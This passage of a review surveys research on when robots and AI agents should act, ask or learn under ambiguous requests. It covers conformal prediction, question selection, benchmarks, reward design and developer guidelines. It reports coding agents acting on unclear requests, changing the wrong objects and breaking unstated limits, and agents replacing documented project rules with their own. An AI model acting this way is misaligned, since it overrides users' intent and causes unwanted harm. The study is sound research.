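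Language models are often overconfident, so KnowNo doesn't treat these scores as true probabilities. It sets a cut-off using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past examples to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. A person has marked the right option for each past request. KnowNo looks up the scores the model gave those options and picks a cut-off low enough that nearly all of them would have passed.

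Suppose Robbie has nine past requests, and the right options scored 0.92, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.43, 0.22 and 0.09. Harriet wants the right option to pass at least 80 percent of the time, so the allowed failure rate, ε, is 0.2. With *N* past examples, the cut-off is the *k*th lowest score, where *k* is (*N* + 1) × ε rounded down. Here *k* is 2, so the cut-off is 0.22. Harriet now asks for coffee, and the model scores the options like this:

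| Option | Score | Passes the cut-off of 0.22? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Bring black coffee | 0.48 | yes |
| B. Bring coffee with milk | 0.31 | yes |
| C. Bring decaf | 0.12 | no |
| D. Bring iced coffee | 0.06 | no |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.03 | no |

Two options score at least 0.22, so Robbie asks whether she wants her coffee black or with milk. If black coffee had scored 0.85 and nothing else had reached 0.22, Robbie would have brought it without asking.

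The method works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores, from lowest to highest. It falls below the cut-off only if it is one of the two lowest, which happens two times in ten. This holds however accurate the language model is. If the model often gave the right option a low score in the past, the cut-off will be low, more options will pass, and Robbie will ask more often.

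### What the guarantee promises

The 80 percent in this example is an average over many possible sets of past examples, and an unlucky set could do worse. Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the set they had, so they used 400 examples and aimed a little above their target. To be 99 percent sure of getting at least 85 percent right, they would have to aim for about 89 percent.

The method guarantees, with 99 percent probability over which past examples the researchers collected, that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of new tasks. The guarantee assumes that the past and new tasks are independent samples from the same source. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the written description of the scene includes the objects that matter, and that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses.

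Harriet could easily break the first assumption. If Robbie collected its examples in an office with free coffee, the cut-off would be of little use in a town where a cup costs $22. Collecting new examples takes time. Labelling 400 took the researchers an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They suggest that a robot in a home could collect examples by interacting with its user, who would say each time what they wanted.

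Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee holds only on average across requests. Robbie could meet its target and still get the one decaf drinker's order wrong every day, like the robot that brings everybody in the office ordinary coffee.

KnowNo also counts every failure equally. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gave the metal bowl 0.80 and the plastic one 0.15, a robot with a cut-off of 0.22 would microwave the metal bowl without asking. KnowNo would count this as one failed task, the same as bringing the wrong soda. A robot that weighed how much harm a mistake would do would ask here, even if it were much surer that the person meant the metal bowl.

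In other cases, KnowNo asks when it doesn't need to. If a person wants a soda and would be happy with Coke or Sprite, and both pass the cut-off, the robot still asks which one.

### How the robots did

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots. In one test, a wheeled robot in an office kitchen had to pick up objects and sometimes put them in a drawer or a bin. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with a simpler method, which adds options in order of score until their total score passes a set level. They set that level so that the simpler method would choose the right plan as often as KnowNo.

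| | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its target of 85 percent right plans but completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because the assumption that the robot can carry out the chosen step did not always hold. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards options D and E, 87 percent of the plans were still right, but the robot would have asked for help in 86 percent of tasks.

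KnowNo asked in two-thirds of tasks, but the researchers had filled the test with ambiguous requests, so this doesn't show how often it would ask in ordinary use. People in most kitchens would not put up with being asked that often. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked healthy food and disliked sweets. The robot knew only some of these preferences, and it asked at least one question in 92 percent of trials.

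### When a question is the wrong remedy

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot arm generates ten possible movements. A program predicts how each would turn out, and a model that handles images and text describes the predicted results. The model scores these descriptions, along with "none of the above", and a conformal cut-off decides which options pass. If only one movement passes, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks the person a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

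Scoring needs care when a request depends on something the robot doesn't know. One instruction was to put a block in the hole on the person's "dominant-hand side". Suppose every movement the robot has generated ends in the right-hand hole. A model asked directly will choose one of them with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list what the person might mean, then score the movements for each meaning. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the person is left-handed, the option "none of the above" gets a score of about 0.1, because no movement would suit a left-handed person.

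They tested this with 40 instructions for each task, half of them ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin" when there was one bin for clean cups and another for dirty ones. In the cup task, a version without the cut-off raised the success rate over the arm's original program by 45 percent on clear instructions but by only 15 percent on ambiguous ones. Adding the cut-off and the questions raised success on the ambiguous ones by another 15 percent, and learning from corrections added 15 percent more. People controlled the arm for 6 percent of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10 percent when they watched the arm and stepped in whenever they saw fit. Telling the model to reason step by step before scoring worked badly, because it then often treated clear instructions as ambiguous and asked nearly every time.

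Sometimes the robot only needs a better view. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) distinguishes between facts the robot could find out by looking and preferences it can learn only from the person. Liu and Yang's robot has a camera on its arm and can move the camera before deciding whether to ask. They compared it on nine scenes with three robots that never moved the camera, one of which guessed and two of which asked questions.

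In five of the scenes, the robot could work out which object the person wanted by looking, for example by reading small print. The robots that only asked questions also found the right object, but they made the person supply facts the robots could have seen for themselves. In two others, it wasn't clear which medicine the person wanted, and every robot had to ask or guess. The robot that had looked first could ask about the medicines by name. In the last two scenes, the medicine was out of view, and only the robot that moved its camera found it. Each method had only one attempt per scene, so these trials are closer to a demonstration than a measurement, but they suggest that Robbie should check whether there is coffee in the pot before asking Harriet what she would like instead.

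### Choosing the question

Once a robot has decided to ask, it still has to choose what to ask. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a search-and-rescue drone that receives spoken instructions such as "Pick up the medicine and deliver it to the injured person." The drone may have to ask which box holds the medicine, and whether it can fly through an obstacle such as smoke or a net. It works out its best route under each assumption about the obstacles, then asks only about those that could change the route, in the order expected to burden the operator least.

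Fang and colleagues set this burden at 10 points for each interruption and 1 point for each obstacle mentioned. Asking about two obstacles together adds 12 points. Asking about one adds 11, plus another 11 if the answer doesn't settle the route. Asking about them separately is better only if the first answer has more than a 91 percent chance of settling the route. By the same reasoning, Robbie should usually ask Harriet about milk and sugar together.

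Researchers tested a drone that asks questions selectively, running 25 simulated scenarios five times each. It succeeded every time, as did a drone that asked about everything, but it asked 56.8 percent fewer questions. A drone that never asked succeeded in 71 percent of the simple scenarios and 40 percent of the complex ones. In tests with a real drone and three spoken commands, the selective drone asked an average of 1.3 questions, compared with 2.7 for the drone that asked about everything.

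The same system has a silent mode, in which the drone infers what a person is doing from their position and direction of movement. It joins them if the task needs two agents and otherwise takes a different task. In the real-world tests, this reduced the time needed by 25.4 percent compared with a drone that went to the nearest unfinished task. The system uses either questions or movement cues, depending on the type of task. Fang and colleagues want a future version to watch first and ask when it is unsure what the person's movements mean.

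A question can also be informative but hard to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, choose questions by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty, and break ties by how easily people can answer. Suppose there are four cups of the same size, two white, one blue and one green, each with a different label. If Harriet is equally likely to want any of them, the uncertainty is 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. Asking about colour removes 1.5 bits on average, because half the time the answer is white, which leaves two cups. Asking about size removes none, and asking about the label removes all 2, so the robot asks about the label.

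To find out what people can easily answer, the researchers showed pictures of objects to 1,200 people. After closing each picture, people ranked the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. They ranked writing first for books, drinks and packaged treats, colour first for cups and bins, and shape first for soft toys. Material and size ranked low for everything.

They then tested the questions on scenes from a set of 120. After one question, their method identified the right object 88.5 percent of the time. A model that could ask any question did so 79.4 percent of the time, and one told to ask about a single feature of its choice did so 73.7 percent of the time. People also found the new method's questions the easiest to answer. In one scene it asked, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" The unrestricted model's question for that scene ran to several sentences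 and mentioned a book about software.

The test used only scenes where one good question could resolve the ambiguity, and people answered questions about pictures on a screen instead of interacting with a live robot. The method also starts by treating every object as equally likely, but Robbie would usually know more than that. If Harriet nearly always takes the blue cup, it may be best for Robbie to bring it without asking.

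### Finding out what is missing

A robot can notice that something is wrong with a request and still ask about the wrong thing. In *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot could identify the problem. Their system turns an image into a *scene graph*, which lists objects, their features and the relations between them, such as "the yellow block is inside the red bowl". A language model then looks up parts of the graph as it reasons, instead of relying on a general description of the scene.

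In 300 of their 400 simulated trials with one robot, they added one of three problems: two objects fitted the request, none did, or the request used a vague word such as "something". The robot had to say which problem it faced and got an answer only if it was right. The table compares their system with Inner Monologue, an earlier method that gives a language model feedback from its surroundings. Both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

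| Problem | Scene graph: noticed | Scene graph: task done | Inner Monologue: noticed | Inner Monologue: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects fit | 77% | 51% | 70% | 62% |
| No object fits | 96% | 86% | 81% | 48% |
| Vague word | 99% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

The scene graph helped most when the requested object was missing. A robot is unlikely to overlook a search for a purple bowl that returns nothing, so one using this method at Harriet's gas station would probably have reported that there was no coffee. When two objects matched the request, a robot using the scene graph noticed the problem more often than one using Inner Monologue but completed fewer tasks. Rana and colleagues point out that a robot can pick either of two red blocks and still satisfy the words of the request.

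Removing the relations between objects from the graph reduced overall success from 78 to 44 percent, and giving the model the whole graph at once instead of letting it look things up reduced it to 39 percent. In 200 further trials, two robots could each see only part of the table and had to ask each other about the rest. They succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the best earlier method. All the trials were simulated. In a real kitchen, the model might put a wrong relation in the graph and then reason from it.

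### Which cup, but seldom what price

In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) argue that robotics researchers confuse uncertainty, ambiguity and vagueness. A robot is *uncertain* if it lacks information, for example because the toy car it must fetch is out of sight. A request is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct meanings, such as a request for "the apple" when there are three. It is *vague* if it contains a word with no sharp boundary, such as "thoroughly" in "clean this table thoroughly".

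Applied to the tests so far, these distinctions show how narrow the questions have been.

| Study | What the robot had to find out | Price, purpose or side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Whitney and colleagues | which of six items | none |
| Ren and colleagues | which object, how many, where to put it | a metal bowl in a microwave |
| Yuan and colleagues | which bin or hole | none |
| Liu and Yang | which book, box or medicine | what a medicine is for |
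| Fang and colleagues | which box, which obstacles are passable | none beyond the route |
| Terashima and colleagues | which book, drink, toy or other object | none |
| Rana and colleagues | which block or bowl, where to put it | none |

Sun and colleagues say that KnowNo deals with uncertainty and ambiguity but overlooks vagueness. This is a little harsh, because one of KnowNo's tests included requests to move "a few blocks". But KnowNo handled "a few" by listing particular numbers, which works for blocks but less well for "not too strong" or "soon".

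Asking about price is harder still. Harriet doesn't mention money when she says "fetch some coffee", so Robbie's problem is what Sun and colleagues call uncertainty, rather than vagueness or ambiguity in her words. Robbie can see two cups on a counter but not her spending limit, so it would have to think of the question unprompted. Questions about which object to fetch are also easier to study, because researchers can check whether the robot picked up the right thing. To check a price limit, they would have to find out what somebody would really have paid.

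Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method for asking permission to cross a carpet or open a door does address side effects, but they tested it only in simulated rooms. Other work addresses the purpose behind a request. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) describes a robot that responds to "I'm thirsty" by searching its surroundings for cups and drinks. It planned correctly more than 80 percent of the time. *CLARA* (2026) asks clarifying questions about vague and abstract commands. In a user study, the resulting images matched people's intentions better, but the researchers have yet to extend the system to moving robots.

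The high success rates in these studies are therefore good evidence that a robot can find out which cup Harriet means, but they provide little evidence about whether it would ask before spending her $22. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't help with that either, unless the past examples included similar prices and somebody labeled each one with what the person wanted.

### How people react to being asked

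Whitney's and Fang's robots both weighed the value of an answer against the trouble of giving it, using numbers the researchers chose. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried to measure that trouble directly. Thirty people aged 18 to 22 each memorised ten words, walked to one of several stations and wrote the words down there. A robot brought the pen they needed, and on the way it asked where they were going. The researchers varied the wording of the question, the distance between robot and person, and whether the robot asked at the start or midway. The robot asked questions in 450 trials.

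The questions made people only slightly worse at remembering the words. But people rated the robot as more distracting and less helpful than one that didn't ask.

This result probably overstates how much people dislike useful questions. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which always brought the right pen, whatever the person answered. The questions had no visible benefit, so anyone who noticed would reasonably find them pointless. Every participant also started with the trial that had no questions, so tiredness or boredom could have lowered the later ratings. Harriet might mind questions less if she had once received the wrong coffee because Robbie didn't ask.

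*Is That Clear?* (2026) found a more favourable reaction to a software assistant's clarifying questions. People who answered them felt better understood, were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check the assistant's work. They did not trust it significantly more or rate its responses as significantly more useful (5.6 on average, against 5.4 without questions). Evaluating the responses took about the same mental effort either way. The two results are compatible because these people were already talking to the assistant, while Mannem and colleagues' participants were trying to remember ten words. Robbie could ask Harriet about milk while she is making the request and leave her alone once she has gone back to work.

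That isn't always possible, because some questions come up only after the robot has looked around. The robot in *ProCompNav* (2026) explores a room for one to three minutes and asks three yes-or-no questions to find the right object. It can ask them all at the end, after a long wait, or spread them out and begin sooner. Fang and colleagues' points would favour a single interruption, but they don't include waiting time.

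A robot's questions can also change what people think it understands. In Whitney and colleagues' study, many people used phrases such as "the spoon to the left of the bowl", which the robot couldn't interpret. It asked "this one?" and usually ended up with the right spoon anyway. Afterwards, six of the 16 people thought it had understood the phrase. Someone who believes that may rely on such phrases even when the robot is confident enough not to ask.

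## Whether current language models notice ambiguity and ask

Many of the robots described so far used a language model to work out what a person meant, so Robbie's questions will depend partly on how well such models detect unclear requests. Researchers have tested this far more on software assistants than on robots. These assistants also act on short requests, for instance by changing files, cancelling an order or restarting a service. Their users leave out the same kinds of things as Harriet, and a wrong guess can do damage before anyone sees it.

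### Unsure but not asking

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a person tells an AI model which pieces to place. The person sees the finished pattern of four pieces, and the model sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the pattern. If the person says, "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left," and the model has two pink spirals, it can place one or ask which one the person means.

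The researchers took instructions that people had given in earlier sessions and replayed them to three OpenAI models, once with pictures of the pieces and once with written descriptions.

| Model | Asked a question (pictures) | Asked a question (descriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% of turns | 1.6% of turns |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

The models needed to ask more often. With pictures, only 53 percent of the pieces GPT-4.1 placed were right, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5 and 67 percent for GPT-5.5. If Robbie were 53 percent sure of Harriet's drink and a mistake would lose her 8 points, as in the earlier example, a correct answer from her would be worth about 3.8 points.

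Poelitz and colleagues checked whether the models asked at the right moments by comparing their questions with the original sessions, in which the AI had nearly always placed a piece without asking. With pictures, GPT-5 asked on 22.3 percent of the turns where the original piece was wrong and 11.1 percent of those where it was right. It was therefore more likely to ask on difficult turns, but it did not ask on most of them. With written descriptions, the figures were 29.4 and 26.5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for a useful comparison. The check is rough because GPT-5 may have known the right piece on some turns that went wrong in the original sessions.

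When the researchers separately asked the models how likely each piece was, the models did spread their probabilities over more pieces as the wording got vaguer. But the spread hardly changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, even though the error rate rose from 19 to 50 percent. A model would often switch its first choice to one of the lookalikes and stay almost as confident. If Harriet asks for the blue mug and there are three blue mugs on the shelf, such a model could pick the wrong one and be nearly sure it was right.

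Unreliable confidence is a problem for any robot that asks only when its confidence is low. GPT-4.1 stated higher confidence in a right placement than in a wrong one only about 65 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. At that level, a robot with a cut-off like KnowNo's could meet its guaranteed success rate only by asking very often.

### What the person notices

Harriet might catch the mistake herself if Robbie told her what it was doing. In a second experiment, 210 people in the UK read recorded exchanges from the puzzle and said whether they would accept the AI's move or step in. The AI had chosen the right piece 36 percent of the time. Its replies were often as short as the instructions and sometimes just repeated them.

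| What people saw | Accepted wrong pieces | Accepted right pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The original reply | 78% | 79% |
| The reply plus an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus expressions of doubt on wrong pieces only | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus expressions of doubt when the AI was unsure | 50% | 60% |
| The original reply and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

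With the original replies, people could not tell right pieces from wrong ones. Describing the piece helped, with almost no downside, so Robbie would do better to say "I'm making you a decaf with oat milk" than "I'm making your coffee." Expressions of doubt helped a lot when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them to about half of the wrong pieces. When the doubts were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, some also landed on right pieces, and people's acceptance of right pieces fell from 87 to 49 percent. The participants judged recordings and could not talk to the AI, so the study measured what they said they would do.

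### Asking which one, but not how bad a mistake would be

Tests of coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files for a programmer, show which kinds of gap in a request lead them to ask a question. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 tasks from the routine work of keeping software running, such as deleting old versions of code or restarting a service. They wrote each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how clearly it identified the object, and whether a mistake would affect a small test area or a system that other people relied on.

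The agents usually acted. Requests that left the object unclear caused the most trouble. When the request named a unique object and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 percent of the time. When the request used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several things, this fell to 8.6 percent, and the agent changed the wrong object 75.1 percent of the time.

Agents acted on almost the same share of requests whether the damage would be contained (65.5 percent) or could spread to others (64.0 percent). This conflicts with the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking. An agent like this would be hardly any more likely to check which milk Harriet wanted if the wrong one would make her ill.

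Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask about objects because such questions are easy to phrase. An agent that can see three matching files can list them and ask which one the user means, but it has no such list when the aim is vague or the setting is dangerous. The robot studies described earlier had a similar bias.

How often an agent asked also depended on the model and on its *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes it information. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5 percent of runs in Anthropic's own harness, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent of runs in a harness called OpenCode. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 10.5 percent in OpenCode. A robot maker could therefore change how often Robbie asks without changing the model, perhaps just by giving the robot an obvious way to ask.

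These were not the strongest models even when the study appeared in July 2026, and the researchers switched off the confirmation steps that many users leave on. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what prompts a model to ask a question than of how often today's agents overstep.

### Limits that nobody mentions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of Harriet's unstated spending limit. The researchers took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the limits on what the agent could do. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and kept to all the original limits, including any that the request no longer mentioned.

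| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents usually failed to finish when they were not told the goal, which a user would notice. Without being told the limits, they finished as often as ever but broke a limit every time they finished. Some of this result reflects the design of the test, because an agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule it had no way to know about. But many of the limits concerned private information or actions the task did not need. An agent that left alone whatever it had no reason to touch, as Russell recommends, should have met more of them.

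Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To get the last column, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent had asked something and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete request. The estimate is generous because it assumes a full and correct answer. Even so, asking would have rescued almost none of the runs in which the request left out limits, though it would have rescued many in which the request left out the goal. Agents seldom noticed that limits were missing, so they rarely asked about them.

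Some tests give agents a hint, as in *LHAW* (2026), where the prompt warns them that the task may be missing critical information and tells them to use a tool for asking the user. They still have to decide whether to ask and what to ask about, but the test is easier than an ordinary request, such as Harriet's for coffee, which comes without a warning.

### Requirements the user has not thought of

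Asking does not help when the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does this will charge customers twice. The owner could not have warned the agent because he or she hasn't looked at the records. Robbie would face the same situation if Harriet saw that the jar was empty and asked it to order more beans, but a delivery note she hadn't seen on the counter showed that some were already on the way.

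Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that the agent could discover from the files or by running tests. The user's first instruction covered at most two of them, and an agent succeeded only if it met all five. With complete instructions, eight leading models succeeded in 61 to 83 percent of tasks. With the partial instructions, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64.1 to 10.9 percent.

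The researchers tested Russell's distinction directly by also telling the models to treat the instruction as the complete specification. All eight models met more of the requirements on their first attempt when told to treat it as evidence instead, by 16 to 34 percentage points. This was still far from enough. When Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures, they found that in 21 the agent never fixed a problem printed by a test it had run. In 25 others, it had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.

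These results count against the objection that a capable machine will understand what we mean. The models could do the tasks when someone spelled them out, and they could have found evidence for the parts left unstated, but they usually missed something. The test does not settle whether more capable machines would understand. Models should also do better on everyday requests, because the researchers chose tasks whose obvious reading was incomplete.

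### Rewarding useful questions

Developers could train models to ask better questions, but they need some way to score a question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score it by how much the answer helps a model to predict what the user really wants. They trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to watch an agent at work and decide after each step whether to ask the user something. The reward for a question is

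*R* = (1/*L*) × [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)]

Here *G* is the user's true goal written out in words, *L* is its length, *x* is everything that has happened so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. The model gives that exact goal probability P(*G* | *x*) before it asks and P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) after it gets the answer.

Suppose Harriet wants a decaf with oat milk, and Robbie assigns that a probability of 0.2. If asking about milk raises it to 0.8, the reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, before dividing by the length. If Robbie asks whether she is having a good day and learns nothing, the reward is 0, the same as for not asking. If the answer misleads Robbie and the probability falls to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

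In training, the model proposes several questions for the same situation, a simulated user answers each one, and questions with above-average rewards become more likely. Deng and colleagues had the simulated user give details only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it responded to "Can you tell me more?" with everything it wanted, the model would learn to ask that every time.

The question-asking model was trained on tasks from a simulated online shop, then tested on 115 other shop tasks and on 50 from a simulated airline, which it had never seen. Across five different agents, its questions raised the success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. It asked about 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained model asked 2.6, and the success rate was 23.0 percent, slightly lower than with no questions. One agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, did about equally well with either model (39.7 and 39.6 percent),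 but the trained one asked 0.7 questions per task and the untrained one asked 2.7.

The gains are modest partly because missing information was not the agents' main problem. The weakest agent with a reported comparison succeeded in 15.4 percent of tasks when the request was vague and in only 18 percent when it had the user's full intentions from the start. Asking questions added 2.4 points and could hardly have added much more. The airline results are also noisy because there are only 50 tasks, so each is worth 2 points.

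The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers scored its questions. When they used another language model to judge each question, success on the airline tasks fell to 8.0 percent, below the 14.3 percent the same agent reached without asking questions. A question can sound sensible without being useful. When they rewarded only the final probability of the true goal, without subtracting the earlier one, success fell on both sets of tasks. This method gives a question a high reward whenever the goal was already obvious.

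As Deng and colleagues raised the number of questions allowed per task, average success climbed from about 15 to over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell, probably because the extra exchanges distracted the agent. Real people would probably lose patience before that point, but the simulated user never gets tired of answering. The reward also subtracts nothing for the user's time, so a question that taught the model almost nothing would still bring a small reward. And because the reward measures how much information an answer gives, not how much it helps the decision, it would favour a question about milk even in a kitchen with only one kind. A developer could subtract a fixed amount for each question, but would have to learn from real people how large that amount should be.

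### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers publish descriptions of how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret what people want neither too literally nor too liberally. It says helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", not "naive instruction-following". A robot that brought Harriet a spoonful of dry grounds would be interpreting her request too literally. If it decided she needed an early night and brought her camomile tea, that would be too liberal, because the constitution also wants Claude to treat people as adults who can decide what is good for them.

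Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgement instead of giving it strict rules, because rules often don't cover every situation. Russell makes the same objection to prohibitions. Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to check, and it keeps a few absolute rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Within limits OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it. This is close to Russell's view of requests, and "ordinarily" allows exceptions such as the desert gas station.

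In an earlier account of the same document, OpenAI explained why its models should still follow instructions from the company, developers and users even when some people might disagree with the result. A robot that followed instructions this way would bring Harriet her fourth coffee of the day if she asked for it. OpenAI reasoned that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

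The standards "neither too literally nor too liberally" and "faithfulness" don't specify when a model should ask. Anthropic says it wants Claude, like Liu and Yang's robot, to look up what it can and ask the user only about preferences or intent. During training, it puts Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Anthropic also recognises that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked more than the other models that Ji and colleagues tested, which fits this account, though their test could not show why.

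### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, its coding agent, for real work. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

People with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns, where a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. More experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent. They also let the agent act without approving each step more often, in over 40 percent of sessions by their 750th, compared with about 20 percent when they were new. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Harriet might likewise approve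 every purchase in Robbie's first week and later call out only when she sees it reaching for the wrong jar.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stops and interruptions into groups. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
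| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Vague requests account for only 13 percent of the stops, but offering a choice between approaches is often another way to find out what the user prefers. A question might have saved time in some of the cases where users interrupted with context or corrections.

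The data come from one company's product, and most users were programming. Anthropic points out that the data cannot show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. Some of its questions may have been unnecessary. When a user didn't interrupt, the agent may still have guessed wrong without the user noticing, just as people in the puzzle study accepted most of the wrong pieces. Programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works.

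Unlike tests with simulated users, usage data capture how real people respond to being asked. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier figure from Anthropic that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those actions may well have been fine, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests, and then their approval gives the agent very little information. By spring 2026, according to Anthropic, users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so even brief questions could add up.

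To check whether coding agents guessed correctly, Liu and colleagues compared what the agents did with what programmers turned out to want in records of 100 real sessions. In 56 percent of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements afterwards, and the agent could have inferred 52 percent of these from the project itself. For the rest, it would have had to ask, or the user would have had to see the work before knowing what was missing. The 52 percent figure may be too high, because it's easier to see what an agent could have inferred once the answer is known.
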